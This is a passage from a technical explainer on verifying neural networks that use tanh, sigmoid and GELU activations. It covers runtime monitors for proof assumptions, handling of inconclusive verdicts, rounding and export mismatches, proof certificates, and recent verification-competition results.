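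Reducing an interval pattern is harder than reducing an on/off pattern, because each neuron's interval can be widened by degrees rather than only kept or dropped. In the tanh example, interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1.2 if both pre-activations are at most 0.693, but also if one is at most 0.9 and the other at most 0.52. Infinitely many pairs of bounds between these also work, and none of the regions defined by the loosest pairs contains another.

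With curved functions, the verifier can fail to prove a true property, so the reduction may also keep constraints it could have removed. The resulting pattern is still a valid specification but may not be minimal.

### Checking an assumption while the network runs

A running network computes every pre-activation anyway, so a monitor can test an imposed assumption l ≤ z ≤ u with two comparisons per neuron. If every test succeeds, the proved property holds for the current input. If one fails, the proof doesn't apply, and the system needs another way to stay safe.

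This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that one part of a system is safe under an assumption about another part, then show separately that the assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes monitors for cases where a proof covers only some inputs. These monitors switch the system to a fail-safe action whenever an input falls outside the proved regions.

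*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes an assume-guarantee proof inside a single network. The assumption is a set that contains all the values one hidden layer takes on the training data. The verifier proves safety for the remaining layers without analysing the earlier ones. New inputs may produce values outside this set, so the developer accepts the proof on condition that a monitor warns when this happens.

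Suppose that in the tanh version of the example, the training data put both pre-activations in [−0.6, 0.6]. The output is then at most 1.074, which proves y ≤ 1.2 under this assumption. The monitor would treat three new inputs as follows:

- At (0.3, 0.2), the pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.1. The monitor accepts the input, and the proof guarantees the property.
- At (0.8, 0.1), they are 0.9 and 0.7. The monitor warns, and the property is indeed false, since y is 1.32.
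- At (0.7, −0.6), they are 0.1 and 1.3. The monitor warns, but y is only 0.96, so this is a false alarm.

A warning thus means that the guarantee does not apply to that input, though the output may still be correct. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an activation pattern may be unfamiliar because the developers collected too little data or because the input differs in kind from the training data.

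### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors come without a proof and only compare new inputs with the training data. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record, for each class, the on/off patterns that all its correctly classified training images produce in a layer near the output. In operation, the monitor warns if a new image's pattern isn't among those recorded for its predicted class. To reduce false alarms, it can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons.

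The table shows the results for handwritten digits, with 40 monitored neurons. The last column follows from the network's error rate of 1.19%.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Share of these that were misclassified | Share of all misclassified images with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

More tolerance makes each warning more informative, but the monitor then misses most of the errors.

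Cheng and colleagues require the monitored neurons to be ReLUs, while the rest of the network can use any activation function. Monitoring doesn't need this restriction, because it doesn't depend on the neuron being linear in either state. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) allows thresholds other than zero, such as a neuron's average value, so the same method can produce on/off patterns for tanh neurons. But these patterns don't record how far a value lies from the threshold.

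Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record intervals of neuron values instead of on/off status and make no assumption about the activation function. For each class, they group the layer's outputs on the training images into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an image if the layer's output lies in one of the boxes for the predicted class.

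Their small example has two ReLU neurons. Their values on the training inputs lie in the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] for one class and [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] for the other. Both neurons are active for every training input of the second class and for two of the five in the first. An on/off monitor would therefore accept the pattern "both active" for either class, even though the boxes don't overlap.

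Boxes also take less memory. The on/off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, while the box monitor needs two numbers for each neuron in each box. On handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues report 8 seconds to build the boxes for four layers, compared with 48 seconds for an on/off monitor on one layer. The 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds. Checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with boxes and 17 with on/off patterns.

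### False alarms and coverage

A box around the training data is often slightly too small, because a new image of a familiar kind can produce a value just outside it. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) defines box monitors with a separate buffer for each neuron, while Henzinger and colleagues enlarge all sides by the same percentage. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Larger boxes also let more unknown digits through, so Henzinger and colleagues recommend enlarging them no further than necessary.

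A buffer lets every neuron move slightly outside its interval, whereas an on/off monitor that tolerates two differences lets any two neurons change phase, however much their values change.

If the monitor checks a proof's assumptions, its boxes can grow only as far as the proof allows. In the tanh example, the box [−0.6, 0.6] for both neurons covers 18% of the input square. The earlier proof of y ≤ 1.2 allows [−2, 0.693], which raises the coverage to 60%. For inputs spread evenly over the square, the monitor would then warn on 40% of them. The property is false for only 7% of inputs, so warnings on the other 33% would be false alarms.

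Adding the two unequal boxes from the earlier proofs raises coverage to 88% and cuts false alarms to 5%. Each box needs its own proof, but a violation still can't pass the monitor.

The larger boxes make the monitor worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. At (−1, 0), both pre-activations are −1, far outside the training range of [−0.6, 0.6]. The enlarged monitor accepts this input, which is correct because y is well below 1.2. A developer who also wants to know when inputs no longer resemble the training data needs a second monitor with the original box.

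Real inputs aren't spread evenly, so the number of warnings has to be estimated from data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for a system that uses a camera to steer taxiing aircraft. Their assumptions restrict the sequence of the network's outputs, so they don't depend on its activation functions. The researchers use the network's recorded behaviour to estimate the probability that it will violate these assumptions in operation, which shows how restrictive the monitor would be.

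## Checking a result on a non-ReLU network

A monitor that checks a proof's assumptions can protect a system only if the proof is correct. So anyone who relies on a verification result for a tanh or GELU network needs to know what the result establishes and how it could be wrong.

### What each verdict establishes

"Proved" means that no input in the given set breaks the property, provided the verifier is sound and analysed the right network. Some tools return this verdict on weaker evidence. SobolBox bases it on sampling, and the verifier NNV, according to Ladner and colleagues, has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It therefore helps to check which method produced the verdict.

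A counterexample counts only if the real network, and not just its relaxation, breaks the property there.

An "unknown" verdict doesn't show whether the property is true. With a complete method on a ReLU network, it means that time or memory ran out, but on a tanh network even unlimited time might not have helped. The verdict is common in either case. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers. It left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the properties of one network.

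The counts of proved, refuted and undecided properties give a range for how many are true. On the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 100 properties, attacks refuted 8, and 30 remained undecided, so between 62 and 92 are true. Quoting only the 62 would hide how wide that range is.

### Finding the cause of an "unknown"

Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.55 in the tanh version of the example, but the verifier can only prove y ≤ 1.561. The largest value that a gradient search for counterexamples finds is y = 1.523, at (1, 0), so the true maximum lies between 1.523 and 1.561. Since 1.55 is inside this range, these results don't show whether the property is false or the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it. How the search progressed gives further evidence.

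| Likely cause | What the search shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The property is false | Undecided subproblems gather around one input, and their bounds stay above the limit | Run the network there and start an attack from that input |
| The initial bounds are too loose | The first bound is far above the attack's best value, and splitting hardly lowers it | Tune the lines, tighten the intervals of the hidden layers, or test a smaller input set |
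| The splitting is poor | The bound falls, but slowly | Use another rule for choosing neurons or cutting points, with the same time limit |

The false property y ≤ 1.52 shows why the first row matters. Only about one input in 11,000 violates it, so a test with 1,000 random inputs would usually find no violation. But the undecided subproblems would be concentrated near (1, 0), and running the network at that point gives y = 1.523, which disproves the property.

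A true property with almost no margin produces the same pattern. In that case, it helps to try a slightly weaker property. If the verifier quickly proves a limit 0.01 higher, the original property either holds or fails by at most 0.01, which may be good enough for the application.

Shi and colleagues' sigmoid networks illustrate the other two causes. The researchers suspected that loose initial bounds were the problem on the nine-layer network. A better score for choosing neurons resolved many of the cases that had earlier come back "unknown" on a four-layer network.

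### Unsound lines and missing assumptions

A proof for a curved activation function depends on every line the verifier draws, and one bad line can invalidate it. Checking an upper line for tanh takes only four points: the two ends of the interval, and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The gap between the line and the curve is always smallest at one of these, so a line that is high enough at all of them is high enough everywhere. (Any of the points that lie outside the interval can be ignored.)

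For the line 0.420z + 0.342 on [−2, 2], the points are −2, −1, 1 and 2:

| z | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | −0.498 | −0.078 | 0.7620 | 1.182 |
| tanh(z) | −0.964 | −0.762 | 0.7616 | 0.964 |

The line passes the check, but it almost touches the curve at z = 1. The faulty tanh rule discussed earlier would fail at the left end of [−2, 0.1]. Four points are also enough for sigmoid and GELU, because their slopes take any given value at most twice.

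The write-up of a correct proof can also be wrong if it omits an imposed assumption. Attacking the claim as written, over the whole input set, can expose the omission. The earlier claim that y ≥ 0 holds when both pre-activations lie in [0, 1]. If the write-up left out that condition, an attack would soon find a counterexample such as (−1, 0).

### Rounding

Most verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

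*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to refute a robustness claim. Curved functions such as tanh add another source of error, because a computer can only approximate their values, and the last digits may depend on the software library. ReLU needs no rounding because it returns either 0 or z.

The usual protection against rounding error is outward rounding, which rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the tanh example, the maximum of y is 1.5231883 to seven decimals. A verifier that rounds to the nearest six decimals gets 1.523188 and would wrongly conclude that y never exceeds it. Outward rounding gives 1.523189.

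This covers the verifier's own arithmetic. To cover the running network as well, the verifier must widen each interval by the largest rounding error the network can make at that step. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier that handles sigmoid and softmax, claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU. A user of another tool can at least check the margin between the computed bound and the limit in the property. A bound of 1.54 for the property y ≤ 1.55 leaves a margin of 0.01, which is normally far larger than the rounding error in a network this small, although that isn't a guarantee.

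Rounding also affects counterexamples. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found some that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong.

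| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The larger numbers may be unfair to some tools. Ladner and colleagues point out that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so one tool can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output missed the limit by up to 0.0001, it still earned points, but the organisers no longer counted it as evidence against another tool's proof.

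### The verified network and the deployed one

A proof applies to the file the verifier read. Developers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format for verification, and George and colleagues describe how the export can change what the network computes. An export that records a single run can miss branches the program takes on other inputs. Padding, the order of the data's dimensions, or the mask that marks which words a transformer should ignore may also change in the export.

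With GELU, the choice of formula for the activation function can cause a mismatch by itself. The exact function and the common tanh-based version differ by up to about 0.0005. In the GELU version of the example, the network satisfies y ≤ 1.95455 with the exact function, where its largest output is 1.95450, but violates it with the tanh-based version, where it outputs 1.95460 at (1, 1).

Researchers sometimes change a network to make it easier to verify. The competition's database-indexing benchmark replaces a tree of several small networks with one larger network, because verifiers have trouble with the step that chooses between the small ones. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead of the standard layer normalisation. In both cases, a proof covers only the modified network.

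Running the verified and deployed networks on the same inputs can reveal a mismatch, but matching outputs on a sample don't prove that the networks are the same. Recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified file at least makes it possible to identify later which network the proof was about.

### Testing the verifier

If an attack finds a counterexample to a property, no verifier can correctly prove that property. On the nine-layer sigmoid network, attacks leave at most 92 properties that could be proved, but Marabou's published score is 96. If both counts refer to the same 100 properties, at least four of the reported proofs are wrong.

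The totals don't show whether the cause was an unsound line, rounding, a different network file or a counting error. A property-by-property comparison would at least identify the false claims. The check would also have found no problem with a score of 90, even if several of the proofs were wrong.

The 2026 competition illustrates this limit. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT received the top score and no penalty. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which their attacks found counterexamples, so the attack-based limit is 200, and any number of claimed proofs stays within it. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. On a different benchmark with sigmoid neurons and eight false properties, ACT gave seven wrong answers. This doesn't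 prove that ACT's transformer results are wrong, but they need independent confirmation.

Benchmarks with known answers give a stronger test. One competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, translates 100 logical formulas into networks. The designers know in advance which half of the formulas have a solution, and therefore which properties are false. Another, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks have difficulty finding. The table shows how some tools did on its 60 properties.

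| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |

PyRAT found few of the planted counterexamples. It left the other properties undecided rather than making a false claim, as a sound verifier should.

The networks in both benchmarks use only ReLU, so finding no errors on them is no evidence that a tool's bounding lines for tanh or GELU are sound. SoundnessBench refers to separate research for tests that include vision transformers. A user can also test a verifier on their own network with a property known to be false, such as y ≤ 1.52 in the tanh example. A verifier that reports this property as proved must have an error.

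### Certificates

A certificate is a record of a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The user then has to trust the checker but not the verifier, which is usually much larger and changes more often.

In the tanh example, a certificate for y ≤ 1.55 could consist of the line 0.420z + 0.342 for each hidden neuron. The checker confirms that both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2] and tests the line at the four points, regardless of how the verifier found it. It then adds the two lines to get y ≤ 0.840x₁ + 0.684, which is at most 1.524.

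TorchLean, which George and colleagues released in February 2026, checks such certificates in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. TorchLean uses the same definition of a network to run it, compute bounds and check certificates, which removes one possible source of mismatches. An outside verifier such as CROWN can supply the bounds, and Lean checks them against that definition. TorchLean can interpret the same network with exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals.

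TorchLean can represent operations such as ReLU, softmax and attention. For exponentials and similar functions, it can take rigorous intervals from outside numerical software. The checker may not have a proved bounding rule for every function TorchLean can represent, so a user with a GELU network should first check that it has one for GELU. TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but the proof doesn't cover the low-level code for this.

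*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) covers verifiers that first shrink the network. The certificate has two parts. One proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's output range always contains the original network's output. In the tanh example, the abstraction could remove the second neuron and replace its output with the interval [−0.964, 0.964]. The remaining neuron adds at most 0.964, so this proves y ≤ 1.95 but not y ≤ 1.55. The method would then refine the smaller network and try again.

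Replacing neurons with intervals works for any activation function with sound interval bounds, and the paper's definition of a network mentions both ReLU and sigmoid. Marabou produces the proof for the smaller network, and the only activation function the paper gives as an example for Marabou is ReLU. Elboher and colleagues call this work in progress and leave the evaluation for later, so there is no evidence yet of how much time or space the method saves.

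A company may want to prove a property without revealing the network's weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) presents PANDA, which does this with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment, a sealed record of the weights that it cannot change afterwards. It then proves that the CROWN bounds for those weights establish the property.

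PANDA supports sigmoid and tanh, and Zhong and colleagues believe it is the first private robustness system to do so. The company searches for good bounding lines outside the cryptographic proof, where computation is fast. Inside the proof, it only has to show that each line is sound, which means checking four inequalities at single points. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, creating a certificate took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds.

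PANDA represents real numbers as integers with a limited number of digits, so the certificate applies to this rounded version of the network. It also certifies bounds from CROWN without splitting, so harder properties will often get no certificate. The user still needs assurance that the deployed network has the committed weights.

Competition verifiers don't yet have to supply certificates for their proofs. Kaulen and colleagues named such certificates as a long-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated the goal in 2026.

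### Competition results on non-ReLU networks

α,β-CROWN won both of the latest rounds. In the main track, it solved 2,575 problems in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, ahead of Vibecheck with 3,108. The totals aren't comparable between years, because the organisers added benchmarks.

The 2026 results for benchmarks with functions other than ReLU are more relevant here. The table counts both proofs and counterexamples.

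| Benchmark | Functions besides ReLU | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Softmax | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| Computer systems | Sigmoid | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| Distribution shift | Sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Object detection | Sigmoid | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| Power-grid planning | Sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
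| Image generation | Some vision transformers | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Total | | 628 | 543 | 517 | 414 | 384 |

None of these four tools gave a wrong answer on these benchmarks. On other benchmarks, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on a ReLU benchmark for classifying sentences. The penalty for one wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so a single error can change a ranking. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but Vibecheck scored higher because α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer.

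The organisers also count an invalid or missing counterexample as a wrong answer, so many wrong answers don't necessarily mean many false proofs. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer reports that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished second with no recorded wrong answers. That is good evidence that it is reliable on similar problems, but certificates would be much stronger evidence, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

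The results are less informative about networks that use only curved activation functions, because most of the networks combine curved functions with ReLU. Tanh and GELU don't appear in the published overview of network types.

### The sizes now within reach

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The network uses ReLU and max-pooling, and some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change. Among the benchmarks with sigmoid neurons, the computer-systems networks have up to 37 million parameters but at most 308 inputs. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the size of the input set and the number of neurons that remain undecided over it.

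The two vision transformers are much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For changes of one brightness step per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. The designers had removed the easiest images and those on which attacks had succeeded, so this share doesn't show how the verifier would do on unselected images.

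Deployed transformers are far larger than those in the benchmark. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about two million times as many as the benchmark models. Most deployed transformers also lack the ReLU neurons that accounted for nearly all of the gains from splitting in Shi and colleagues' transformer experiments.

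### What to state when reporting a verification

- The exact network file, including the version of each activation function, the preprocessing and the number format, and any differences from the deployed network.
- The property and the complete input set.
- Every imposed assumption, and how much of the input set or of realistic data satisfies it.
- The verifier's version, settings, hardware and time limit, and whether its guarantee is absolute or statistical.
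- The bounding rule for each non-ReLU function, and who or what proved it sound.
- Whether the bounds allow for rounding in the verifier and in the running network.
- The numbers of properties proved, refuted and left unknown, with the attack used to look for counterexamples.
- The margin of each proof, and whether a separate program checked a certificate.
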